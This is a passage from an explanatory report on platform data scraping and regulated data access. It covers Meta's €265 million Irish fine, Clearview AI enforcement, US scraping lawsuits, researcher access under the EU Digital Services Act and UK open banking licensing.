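Article 25 is well suited to scraping cases because it applies to the platform, which the regulator can find, so enforcement does not depend on catching the scrapers. It also limits what a platform may do with its own product. The fine came to about 50 cents per person in the data set, many of whom lived outside the EU.

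Meta obeyed the order but has not paid the fine. Silicon Republic reported in May 2024 that, according to an Irish High Court judge, Meta had made the required changes to the DPC's satisfaction and was no longer breaching anyone's rights. Meta had appealed against the fine. Echo Live's *Meta challenges €265m fine from Irish data protection watchdog* summarises its arguments that platforms cannot easily prevent scraping, that the DPC had no good evidence that further measures would have worked, and that a fine this large amounts to a criminal sanction, which only a court should impose. The first argument is reasonable for scraping in general but less persuasive for the contact importer, because Facebook did find a further measure in 2019.

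In 2024 the High Court adjourned the appeal to await an EU ruling on a fine against WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. The Court of Appeal ordered it to resume in March 2025, calling further delay "clearly inimical" to a prompt decision. The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules* (2025) reported that the court expected the EU decision within weeks. In February 2026 the EU's top court allowed WhatsApp to pursue its challenge, according to Business Recorder (2026).

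Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a data protection fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, last updated in April 2026, still lists the €265 million fine as "Pending Appeal", along with every other fine of more than €17 million. The organisations that have paid include a credit union (€5,000), a courier firm and several public bodies. The DPC has collected only two fines from large technology companies, €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

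Companies are entitled to appeal, and Meta may eventually have to pay the fine over the leaked records in full. But a company gains from each year of delay, and this fine has been delayed for about four years. The decision's corrective order changed the product much sooner, so the money collected is an incomplete measure of the regulator's effect.

### What a lost phone number is worth

An Irish fine goes to the Irish government, so users who want compensation have to sue. A German claimant asked for at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeals court in Cologne overturned the award because he had not proved that losing control of his data had harmed him.

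In November 2024 the Bundesgerichtshof overturned most of that decision. Following earlier rulings by the EU's top court, it held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can count as damage in itself. A claimant must prove the loss of control, but need not prove misuse of the data or anxiety. Proven distress can increase the award.

The judges told the lower court to value the loss by considering how sensitive the data was, who could see it, for how long, and whether the person could regain control. For a phone number, the cost of switching to a new one could serve as a guide. They had no objection to a figure of around €100 and thought an award below €10 would probably be too low to be effective. Under the GDPR, compensation may only make up for the loss, so a court cannot raise it to punish the company.

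The judges thought that the default of "everyone" fell short of what Article 25 requires, partly because people rarely change defaults. But they did not settle whether Facebook had broken the law in this man's case, and sent it back to Cologne to examine whether he had validly consented. They rejected his request for an order forbidding Facebook to expose his data through the importer without state-of-the-art security, because they found the wording too vague to enforce. They also rejected his request to be told who had taken his data. Facebook did not know, whereas a platform has the developer's name on file when data is taken through an app.

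The leak affected around six million people in Germany, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook users in Germany can seek compensation for 2018–2019 data misuse* (2024). If each received €100, Meta would owe about €600 million, more than twice the Irish fine. Most will never sue, since few people would go to court alone for that amount.

Germany's federation of consumer organisations has therefore brought a collective action in Hamburg, asking for €100 per person and up to €600 where more sensitive data leaked. The court suggested a settlement in March 2026, but the talks failed. It then suspended the case and referred several questions, mainly about procedure, to the EU's top court, as Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg explained that July. In April 2026 a court in Milan also allowed a class action over the leak, according to PYMNTS's *Court Allows Class Action Against Meta Over Facebook Data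 Breach* (2026). The consumer group behind it says the leak affected more than 35 million users in Italy, according to Verbraucherzentrale Südtirol's *Sammelklage gegen Facebook*.

### Clearview AI

European authorities can usually make Meta respond eventually, because it has offices, staff and revenue in Europe. They may not be able to do the same with a company that has none of these, such as Clearview AI of New York. Clearview copies photographs of people from social networks, news sites and other public pages. It had collected more than three billion by January 2020, when The New York Times made the company widely known, and more than 50 billion by 2024.

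Clearview's software converts each face into a list of numbers that describes its features. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software looks for faces with similar numbers and returns those photos with links to the pages they came from. Someone who has never opened a social media account can be in the database because a friend posted a wedding photo that shows them.

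No single platform could have prevented this. Even if Facebook had blocked Clearview completely, the company could still have found many of the same people on other sites. In 2020, Facebook, Google, Twitter and LinkedIn all demanded that Clearview stop scraping their sites. Its chief executive replied that the company had a constitutional right to collect public information.

Privacy regulators in several countries found that it had broken their laws.

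| Regulator | What it ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2021 | Stop collecting Australians' images and delete those already held | A tribunal largely upheld the findings in 2023. In 2024 the regulator decided not to take further action |
| UK, 2022 | Pay £7.5 million and delete UK residents' data | A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 |
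| Italy and Greece, 2022 | Pay €20 million in each country and delete residents' data | No publicly reported payment |
| France, 2022 | Pay €20 million and delete residents' data within two months | The regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Pay €30.5 million and end the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more | The regulator said it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally liable |

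The four EU countries have fined Clearview more than €95 million in total. Clearview has argued that European law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers there. A French regulator would need an American court's help to collect money from a bank account in New York. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, which could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

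Clearview has also said that it cannot tell which faces belong to residents of a particular place. The claim has some merit, because a photograph alone doesn't show where its subject lives. But during a lawsuit in Illinois, the company said it had begun to filter out pictures whose embedded location data placed them in that state.

Clearview took Illinois more seriously because a 2008 state law lets residents sue companies that collect their face data without consent, in courts that can make Clearview pay. In 2022 the company settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gives the people in the photos a 23% stake in Clearview, then valued at about $52 million. The company could not afford a large cash payment, so their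 compensation depends on how well it does. More than twenty state attorneys general had objected to the deal, partly because it did not require Clearview to change its practices.

### What platforms can do in court

Platforms have also sued to stop scrapers, but American courts have helped them less than one might expect. The best-known case involved hiQ Labs, a small company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might soon quit. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and began blocking it, and hiQ sued to keep its access.

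LinkedIn relied on the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". In April 2022 a federal appeals court in California concluded that this probably does not apply to pages anyone can open without a password, even if the site's owner has sent a letter telling the visitor to stop. The judges also worried that large companies would create "information monopolies" if they could decide who may collect data that they do not own and have made public.

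LinkedIn also argued that hiQ's scraping threatened its users' privacy. More than 50 million members had chosen a setting that stopped LinkedIn from announcing changes to their profiles, perhaps to keep an employer from noticing that they were looking for work. hiQ's product could have alerted the employer anyway. The judges thought that people who make a profile public have little expectation of privacy in it, and that any privacy interest they did have did not outweigh hiQ's interest in staying in business.

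This decision concerned only a temporary order, and hiQ eventually lost the case. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which bans scraping, and its contractors had viewed profiles through fake accounts. In November 2022 the trial judge found that the scraping and the fake accounts broke the agreement, although he left some of hiQ's defences for trial. The following month hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and an order to stop scraping and delete the data. By then it had largely ceased operating.

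Meta relied on contract law, which had succeeded where hacking law failed, in its case against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells public web data. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted their terms, which prohibit automated collection. In January 2024 Edward Chen, the trial judge from the hiQ case, rejected Meta's argument that Bright Data was therefore bound by the ban at all times.

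Chen read the terms as governing the "use" of Facebook and Instagram by people with accounts. Under this reading, a shop that advertises on Facebook would be using its account if an employee logged in and copied profiles, but not if its software opened public pages without logging in, since anyone can view those pages without agreeing to the terms. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta pointed out that Bright Data's tools could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, but Chen did not consider a CAPTCHA equivalent to a password. He also rejected the idea that the ban on scraping could bind former account holders forever. Meta dropped the rest of the case a few weeks later.

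Meta has since rewritten Facebook's terms to cover automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in. This addresses Chen's reading of the wording but may not be enough, because a contract still requires both parties to agree. Putting pages behind a login is more dependable, but it makes them harder for the public and search engines to find. Scraping posts to train AI models has since raised many of the same legal questions.

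The terms might well have applied to the people who abused the contact importer, because it was not an ordinary public page, but Facebook would first have had to identify them. In October 2021 it sued a Ukrainian man, alleging that he had used the importer to collect data on 178 million users and had sold the data. By then the larger data set had been freely available for six months.

### Is public data free to take?

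US courts mostly treated scraping as a dispute between two companies. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog focus on the people whose data is taken, and argue that scraping conflicts with almost every basic principle of privacy law. Those principles call for a company to tell people what it collects, have a specific purpose, take no more than it needs, and let people see or correct their data. A scraper typically takes whatever it can reach, for purposes it may not have decided on yet, from people who don't know it exists.

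The main criticism is of the assumption that information loses its protection once it is public. Many American privacy laws exempt publicly available data. Yet people have long relied for privacy on the effort it takes to find and combine scattered facts. Few people mind if a neighbour sees their workplace on one page and their face on another. Software that collects and combines such facts for millions of people removes a protection that never had to be written down. The Facebook leak and Clearview are both examples.

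Solove and Hartzog would allow scraping where it serves the public interest and the scraper accepts proper safeguards. They would expect platforms to protect their users from other scraping.

Defenders of an open web reply that scraping is an ordinary way of reading it. Every browser downloads a copy of a page, and search engines could not exist without automated collection. Journalists use scraping to investigate companies that would never give them permission. Van der Vlist and colleagues could reconstruct the history of Facebook's permissions only because the Internet Archive had automatically saved old copies of the company's developer pages. If a platform could make scraping illegal by objecting to it, the platform could keep out competitors and critics while still using the same data itself.

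The two positions can be compatible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, supported hiQ against LinkedIn and also supported the Illinois case against Clearview. It objects to letting a website's owner decide who may read public pages, but not to laws on what a company may do with people's faces. Rules about use are probably a better way to separate the Internet Archive from Clearview than rules about collection, since the two collect data in much the same way. But rules about use do little against scrapers who can't be identified or are beyond the regulator's reach, so the platform's own defences matter more in those cases.

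### Making platforms responsible

For this reason, data protection authorities have increasingly looked to the platforms to prevent scraping. In August 2023, twelve of them, including those of the UK, Canada and Australia, issued a joint statement on scraping and sent it to the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. They said that privacy law in most countries still covers personal data on public pages, that social media companies must protect this data from unlawful scraping, and that mass scraping can be a reportable data breach. Facebook's view in 2021, by contrast, was that the leak was not a hack and that such incidents happen regularly.

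The authorities listed measures they expected, such as limiting how many profiles one account can view in an hour, watching for new accounts that search unusually fast, and taking scrapers to court. A similar limit on phone number lookups would have made the contact importer far less useful to scrapers. The authorities accepted that no set of measures stops all scraping, and asked for protection in proportion to how sensitive the data is.

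After discussions with the companies, sixteen authorities published a concluding statement in October 2024. They extended their expectations to smaller firms and to platforms that give others permission to scrape. A platform that sells such permission must have a lawful basis for doing so and should check that the buyer follows the terms. The authorities also reminded platforms that privacy law applies to training AI models on their own users' data.

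Neither statement creates a new legal duty, and a company that ignores one faces a penalty only if an authority proves a breach of its national law, as the DPC did with Article 25. The statements also give platforms a respectable reason to block scraping, which often suits them commercially. Blocking automated visitors protects users from companies like Clearview, but it also shuts out researchers who want to check what the platform is doing. The authorities noted in their 2024 statement that a platform can instead offer outsiders an API, which lets it control what they collect and detect abuse more easily, but this helps only if the platform is willing to offer one.

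## Researchers' loss of access and the EU's legal right to data

Academic researchers long depended on APIs that platforms chose to offer. They used this access to study how people argue about politics, how false stories spread and how well platforms deal with abuse. Platforms withdrew much of it in 2018 and again from 2023, often citing users' privacy. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms, and a public regulator decides who gets the most sensitive kinds.

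### What closed in 2018 and from 2023

Facebook's 2018 restrictions affected research tools as well as commercial apps. Netvizz, built by Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam, was one of the most widely used tools for collecting Facebook data. Facebook made it go through app review again and rejected it without explaining why, and Rieder largely gave up on the tool.

Twitter stayed open to researchers for longer. One Australian project followed the public activity of all 3.7 million Australian accounts. In 2021 Twitter launched a free academic programme that let approved researchers collect up to 10 million posts a month. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and as platforms began to see posts as valuable material for training AI. The new prices were $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 for a million. At the second rate, the old academic allowance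 would cost $50,000 a month. The tools lost as a result included Botometer, which estimated whether an account was automated.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Journalists and researchers had used it to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram, though it mostly covered pages and groups with large followings. Meta had already launched a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which is free but open only to applicants who pass a review.

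### Bruns's argument, and Kogan the academic

Three weeks after Facebook announced its 2018 restrictions, the media scholar Axel Bruns and other researchers published an open letter against them. In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, Bruns (2018) predicted that only two kinds of large-scale research would survive: private studies by platforms and their commercial partners, and covert work by people who knew how to get around the limits. The second prediction held up well. Scrapers kept matching phone numbers to Facebook profiles for 17 months after the restrictions, while the future of Netvizz, a tool researchers used to collect Facebook data, was uncertain.

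A year later, Bruns argued in *After the 'APIcalypse'* that the restrictions also helped the platforms' image. By stressing Kogan's role, Facebook drew attention away from its own business of collecting data for advertising. Small schemes for selected researchers brought good publicity and little risk. Twitter had given data to six of 1,300 applicants in 2013, and chose two of more than 230 proposals in 2018. Facebook backed Social Science One, a body set up by Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford to choose projects that would receive its data. Its first call for proposals told applicants not to investigate Facebook's "internal corporate policies, decisions, or product development". Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) recall in *Post-Post-API Age* that half of the Facebook data set turned out to be missing because of an error.

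Bruns gives the example of a browser tool from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that recorded the political advertisements its users saw on Facebook. In early 2019 Facebook changed the code of its pages so that the tool could no longer recognise the advertisements, and said it was keeping people's information safe. Privacy was a weak reason to block the tool, because its users had installed it to record what they saw.

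Most of the evidence about motive is less direct. The 2018 restrictions also broke calendar and ticketing apps, which suggests that researchers may have lost access only as a side effect. Bruns acknowledges this possibility and notes that company staff disagreed about how to treat outside research.

In a 2018 paper setting out the model for Social Science One, King and Persily called the Cambridge Analytica affair "an academic scandal as well", because it began when an academic broke his agreement with Facebook. Bruns answered that the main responsibility lay with the two companies, which seems right. But his suggestion that Kogan had probably not breached Facebook's developer agreement is hard to accept, because Facebook conceded that Kogan had collected the data legitimately but said he broke its rules by passing it on.

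Other cases support King and Persily by showing that a university post doesn't guarantee careful handling of data. The myPersonality researchers, whose data password ended up on a public website, also worked at Cambridge. In 2014 Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without their informed consent.

To address this, the open letter proposed a research API that would give broad access to university researchers whose work an ethics board or data protection agency approved and monitored. This oversight would have been a safeguard, though an uneven one. A European political communication researcher told Mimizuka and colleagues that ethics committees for social science are not common at many of the continent's universities.

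In his March 2026 keynote lecture, *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, Bruns (2026) still called the Cambridge Analytica scandal a "convenient excuse" for closing APIs. In 2019 he had given researchers four options: walk away, lobby for change, accept the platforms' terms, or break the rules. By 2026, he said, they had tried all four, and the disruption had also led many of them to question how and why they had used API data. They had some reason to, since much of the earlier work on Twitter had studied hashtags mainly because they were easy to collect.

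### What happened when researchers applied

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to share public data with researchers, but the platforms themselves handle researchers' applications for access. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed researchers about the outcomes, recruiting through professional associations and research networks. They received 180 responses and interviewed 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. The table gives the outcomes for the four largest programmes that were still open after CrowdTangle closed, and for all nine programmes in the survey.

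| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Rejected | No decision yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| All nine programmes | 116 | 30 | 22 | 64 |

More than half of the applicants were still waiting, many for over a month. The acceptance rates are rough because respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Some also got access between the survey and their interview. The interviews provide better evidence of the reasons for rejection. X rejected projects as outside the scope of the law without explaining why, and TikTok rejected a publicly funded research institute because it was not a university.

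Access did not always produce usable data. One researcher used TikTok's API to request everything a politician had posted in one month. It returned 10 videos, then 9 when he repeated the request, while the politician's profile showed 12. The Meta Content Library allowed downloads only from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes and profiles with at least 25,000 followers, which excludes many politicians in a small country.

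Another researcher found the Content Library "barely usable" because Meta had designed it so heavily around preventing leaks. Users had to install security software, confirm their identity several times and work inside a virtual environment. Meta's caution is somewhat understandable given the exposure of the myPersonality password, but the people interviewed were asking for public posts, for which these precautions seem excessive.

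Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*, scored 19 large services against eight provisions of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. They gathered the services' documentation between September and November 2024, along with press coverage and earlier research. Two people separately rated each service, from 100 for full compliance down to −25 for a policy that contradicted the law. They agreed on 78% of the ratings and settled the rest by discussion. Search engines averaged 45%, social media 32%, online shops 18% and app stores 12%. The average across all 19 services was about 27%.

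These scores are an unreliable measure of how far platforms broke the law. A service usually got a zero on any point it had not documented, and nobody tested the programmes by applying. Some of the criteria also don't match the legal text. For example, Burnat and Davidson treat Article 40(6) as a duty to supply historical data, but it governs how a regulator decides on a platform's objections. The detailed rules for non-public data also did not yet exist.

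Burnat and Davidson's comparison with commercial access is more useful. X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta all gave business partners far more data than they gave researchers. Platforms say partners pose less risk because they are bound by contracts, but Burnat and Davidson point out that universities also sign data agreements and go through security certification. They accept that people could misuse a research API for surveillance or harassment, which is a reason to check applicants but not to let the platform do the checking.

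### How an Article 40 application works

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The latest additions, made in August 2026, are Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 lets researchers apply to these services for public data and to a regulator for non-public data, which the regulator can require the service to provide.

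The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 2025, sets the detailed rules for access to non-public data. Researchers can ask for records of who is connected to whom, what individual people saw and clicked on, how the platform moderated posts, and the results of its tests of new features. Much of this was never available through an API, and some of it is more revealing than anything Kogan collected. The platform does not ask users for consent, because the law obliges it to share the data. Users' protection therefore depends on how well the regulator vets researchers and controls their use of the data.

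Two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities were among the first to apply. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes their attempt to get data for a study of paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data was public but hard to get through TikTok's API. The rest, such as the posts users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines, was not public.

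Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold. These catalogues are often superficial, but researchers can also request data that isn't listed.

To apply for data, each researcher must show that they work for a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. In the application, the researchers must disclose the project's funding and explain why they need the requested data for the requested period. They must also identify the security and privacy risks and explain how they will reduce them.

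Every EU country has a regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply for vetting to the one in their own country, as the Dutch team did, or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The researchers' own regulator gives only an opinion, and the platform's regulator decides. For TikTok and most other big platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It has 80 working days to decide, but can set a later date if it gives reasons.

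If the regulator approves access, it sends the platform a formal demand called a reasoned request, which sets when access starts and ends and what form it takes. The regulator can let researchers download the data or, if the data is sensitive, require them to use a secure processing environment, a controlled system in which they can analyse the data but not take a copy away. Whoever runs this system must give each researcher a separate login, limit them to the approved data, and log what they do. The regulator can consult data protection authorities about the conditions, and it publishes a summary of every request.

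A platform can ask the regulator to change a data request only if it lacks access to the data, for instance because of encryption, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial concerns can justify tighter conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator decides whether the objection is sound. If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to propose mediation at its own expense, which the regulator may decline. If the regulator accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to begin mediation and at most 40 more to agree. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any stage.

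An application that goes through mediation can therefore take 145 working days, or about seven months, plus the time the regulator needs to consider the objection. This assumes that nobody extends a deadline or sues.

### Forty-nine applications and a fine for X

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, on five of seven criteria. It found that the applicants had not proved they qualified as researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. More substantively, it found that they had not justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that they could meet the security requirements.

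The researchers mostly blamed themselves for the rejection. They had applied before the regulators published guidance, and had prepared the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal procedure under Irish law. They advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This advice is sensible, but it favours large universities. They still thought that access to such sensitive data should come with strict safeguards.

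Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). All of them would have reached the 80-day limit by mid-September, unless the regulators extended it. In a lecture on the scheme in Hamburg on 16 September, the social scientist Katrin Weller said that regulators had not yet approved a single application for non-public data (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

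So the scheme stalled before any request reached the platforms. One regulator with limited staff handles most applications and goes through several rounds of questions with each team. Some applications were probably poor, as Goanta and Iamnitchi say theirs was. More disputes are likely once platforms start receiving requests. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data", and that platforms tend to read it narrowly, as anonymised, predefined sets of numbers. A researcher who wants moderators' guidelines or the text of deleted posts may have to argue that these count as data.

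Enforcement has gone further on public data, where the duty is older. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Companies can contest such findings or offer binding commitments to change before the Commission rules. The online shop AliExpress has made such commitments. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*, the decision followed a two-year investigation and also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its advertising archive, so only part of the fine concerned researchers. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of the public-data duty in May 2026, X was still the only company it listed as fined.

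### Would the scheme have stopped Kogan?

Kogan is a good test of the safeguards because he had the university post that the scheme requires. He would have had to disclose his funding and declare that he had no relevant commercial interests, and a regulator that knew about his contract with SCL should have turned him down. He might have lied, as he did later about what he had passed on. But in a secure processing environment he would have found it much harder to hand over records on 30 million people, and an investigator could have examined the logs, whereas Facebook had only his certificate.

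He might still have got the personality model out by presenting it as a research result. Burnat and Davidson recommend that someone review whatever researchers take out of such an environment, which would help if the reviewer knew what to look for. They also suggest differential privacy for questions about large groups. The platform adds a little random noise to each answer, so that the answer reveals almost nothing about any one person. A researcher could learn whether posts reach women less often than men, but not why a moderator deleted a particular post.

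If the regulator allows a download, the researchers hold their own copy of the data, much like an app developer. Before approving access, the regulator can examine their plans for storing and destroying the copy, and it can withdraw access later. These rules protect the data better than those for app developers on Facebook did in 2014, though a determined researcher could still keep a file.

Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that strict controls will also prevent researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside their team, so other scientists will struggle to check the results. The scheme covers only risks to the EU, although researchers elsewhere can apply. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The month before, Meta had agreed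 to default time limits for American teenagers, and the British government said it expected similar protections. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), who led the writing of the taskforce's report, asks who will be able to tell independently whether such measures work.

The EU scheme is better designed than one that leaves the choice to platforms, because the person who decides has no stake in the research findings. As of September 2026, though, it had protected users mainly because no data had been released. Much of the delay seems fixable without weakening the safeguards. The Irish regulator could hire more staff, universities could agree on standard security documents, and the Commission could press platforms to publish catalogues of the data researchers can request.

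## Open banking: third-party access under licence

Like researchers, some businesses have a legal right to data that another company might prefer to keep. Under the arrangement called open banking, banks in the UK and the EU have had to let other companies read a customer's account, or make payments from it, if the customer agrees. This has applied since January 2018. The UK and the EU also regulate the companies that receive the data, whereas Facebook reacted to misuse of its users' data by closing access.

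### Logging in with the customer's password

Suppose Priya has accounts at three banks and wants a budgeting app to show them together. Before open banking, she would typically have given the app her username and password for each bank. The app then logged in as her and scraped her balances and transactions from the bank's pages. This had all the faults of password sharing that led to OAuth, and they were worse when the password might also allow payments. Because the app's visits looked like Priya's, the bank could not easily limit what the app read or tell which company was reading it.

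If banks had blocked third-party software that logs in with customers' passwords, they would have protected those passwords, but each bank could also have decided whether its customers could use a competitor's product. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wanted more competition in banking, so it ordered the nine largest banks and building societies to build a safer way for third parties to access accounts, and to pay for a body, Open Banking Limited, to maintain common standards for it.

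### From licence to withdrawal

The rules on who may use this route come mainly from the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which put an EU directive into British law. Priya's budgeting app first needs a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's main financial regulator. A company that only reads accounts must register, and one that also starts payments needs fuller authorisation. In both cases, the FCA reviews the company's managers, business plan and plans for protecting sensitive data. The company must also have insurance, or a similar guarantee, against claims over unauthorised use of accounts.

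Priya then chooses her bank in the app and approves the connection on the bank's own site. After that, the app uses a token and the bank's API, much as the photo album company did with Facebook.

The main difference from Meta is that a bank does not choose who receives the data. It must give access to any licensed company its customer has chosen, and the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) explains that it may not insist on a contract first. Access is also free in practice. The bank can refuse a company when it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it must report the refusal to the FCA, so it would have to justify blocking a competitor on weak grounds.

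The budgeting company may use Priya's data only for the service she explicitly requested. Her request for a budget doesn't allow it to sell her spending history to an advertiser. In the UK, the company must also ask her every 90 days whether she still agrees, and must stop collecting data in the background if she doesn't answer. In the EU, the bank must normally make her prove her identity again at least every 180 days.

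If someone takes money from a customer's account through a payment app without the customer's permission, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next working day. The customer doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. If it was the payment app, the bank can recover the money from the app, whose insurance makes it more likely that it can pay. The bank can refuse a refund if the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

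The FCA can fine a company, censure it publicly or ask a court to stop it. It can also cancel the company's licence, for example if the company obtained it with false statements or no longer meets the conditions. Banks check the identity of each company that connects, so they can refuse requests from one that has lost its licence. Cancelling the licence does not erase the transactions already on the company's servers, just as revoking a Facebook token does not erase photos an app has already copied. But the company still has duties under data protection law, and the regulator at least knows who it is and who ran it. Neither Kogan's company nor Cambridge Analytica needed a licence to hold Facebook data.

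### Sixteen million users, more or less

Open banking has attracted a lot of customers. Open Banking Limited counted 40.16 million payments through the nine largest banks in June 2026, 22% more than in November 2025. It also counted 18.81 million user connections, up 14% since November but down 4.2% from May.

One person can account for several open banking connections. *Open banking in 2025* explains that Open Banking Limited cannot identify someone who uses the service with more than one bank brand, so a customer who uses it with three brands would count three times. The FCA's *Open banking* therefore probably overstates the number of people when it says that more than 16 million "users" benefit.

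The nine banks answered 2.81 billion API requests in June, about 150 per connection, or five a day. Some were for payments, but many people who once approved a budgeting app have presumably forgotten how often it checks their account. The limits on purpose and duration are important because a single approval can lead to this much data collection.

According to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026), 145 authorised third parties supported the service in January 2026. The FCA also supervises other payment companies, and nearly 1,200 firms are authorised or registered under the payment and electronic money rules. A national regulator can still manage that number, but Facebook would be much harder to cover this way because it has apps on tens of thousands of popular websites.

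In June, the banks' APIs worked 99.80% of the time by Open Banking Limited's weighted average and 99.35% by its unweighted average. The weighted figure is equivalent to less than an hour and a half of failure in the month, and the unweighted figure to almost five hours. If the weights reflect traffic, as seems likely, the less busy banks had less reliable APIs, and their customers might reasonably blame a budgeting app when the bank's API fails.

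These figures measure use and reliability. They don't show how often licensed companies misused data, how many customers complained, or how much money thieves took through open banking connections. The FCA can cancel licences, but that power is little evidence of how well it detects companies that should lose them. The case for licensing as a protection therefore rests more on its design than on measured results. The design is good, but the 2012 order against Facebook also looked adequate on paper.

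### What it has cost

Opening bank data to third parties took years, whereas Facebook cut off access to its Events data in a day. The CMA made its order in 2017, and the service launched in January 2018. In August 2025, the FCA reported that the CMA had declared its roadmap complete within the previous twelve months.

Banks have had to build and maintain an access route that mostly helps other companies, without charging for it. The UK government acknowledges that this gives them little incentive to invest beyond the minimum. This affects shops, because a shop that accepts a payment straight from a customer's bank account needs to know whether the money is on its way before it hands over the goods. The government is aware that the information banks supply about this may fall short of what other payment methods provide.

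The government also thinks free access was crucial to getting new financial companies started. It wants to protect companies that depend on free access, but it worries that very large companies could use the free APIs on a huge scale, and AI assistants that constantly check accounts could add to the traffic. One option is to let banks charge a company once its requests pass a high threshold.

Banks may charge for the newer services, which creates a different problem for small companies. If all 145 third parties negotiated prices separately with all nine banks, they would need 1,305 agreements, and a start-up with a few employees would be in a weak position in each of its nine negotiations. The government therefore plans to let the FCA require a single pricing system for each scheme and cap prices if necessary. The licence is also a barrier. In 2012 a student could build a Facebook app over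 a weekend, but a student today can't do the same with other people's bank accounts. The licence requirement protects customers from careless developers, but it also prevents some useful products from being built.

Much of the framework is still provisional. The UK government committed to laying new open banking legislation by the end of 2026, and the FCA planned to consult on long-term rules by then. The EU has provisionally agreed on replacements for its payment rules. The European Commission proposed them in 2023 and listed the imperfect functioning of open banking among the problems they should solve.

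### The stalled American rule

The United States has had a similar right in law since 2010. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets consumers obtain their financial data in electronic form, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau did not propose detailed rules until October 2023, when its director was Rohit Chopra, who had voted against the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook. The proposal would have stopped companies that received bank data from "misusing or wrongfully monetizing" it. Access would have expired after a year unless the customer renewed it, according to BCLP's *Open Banking*.

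The final rule of October 2024 covered credit cards and ordinary spending accounts, and banned banks from charging for access. Recipients had to make disclosures to customers and commit to limits on how they handled the data, but the rule did not create a licence like the FCA's. Banks objected to this early on. Vixio's *US Unveils Long-Awaited Open Banking Proposal* reports that Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, asked who would be liable "if something goes wrong" and wanted recipients supervised as closely as banks. The request was reasonable, and the British system partly meets it, though banks also had a commercial interest in keeping competitors out.

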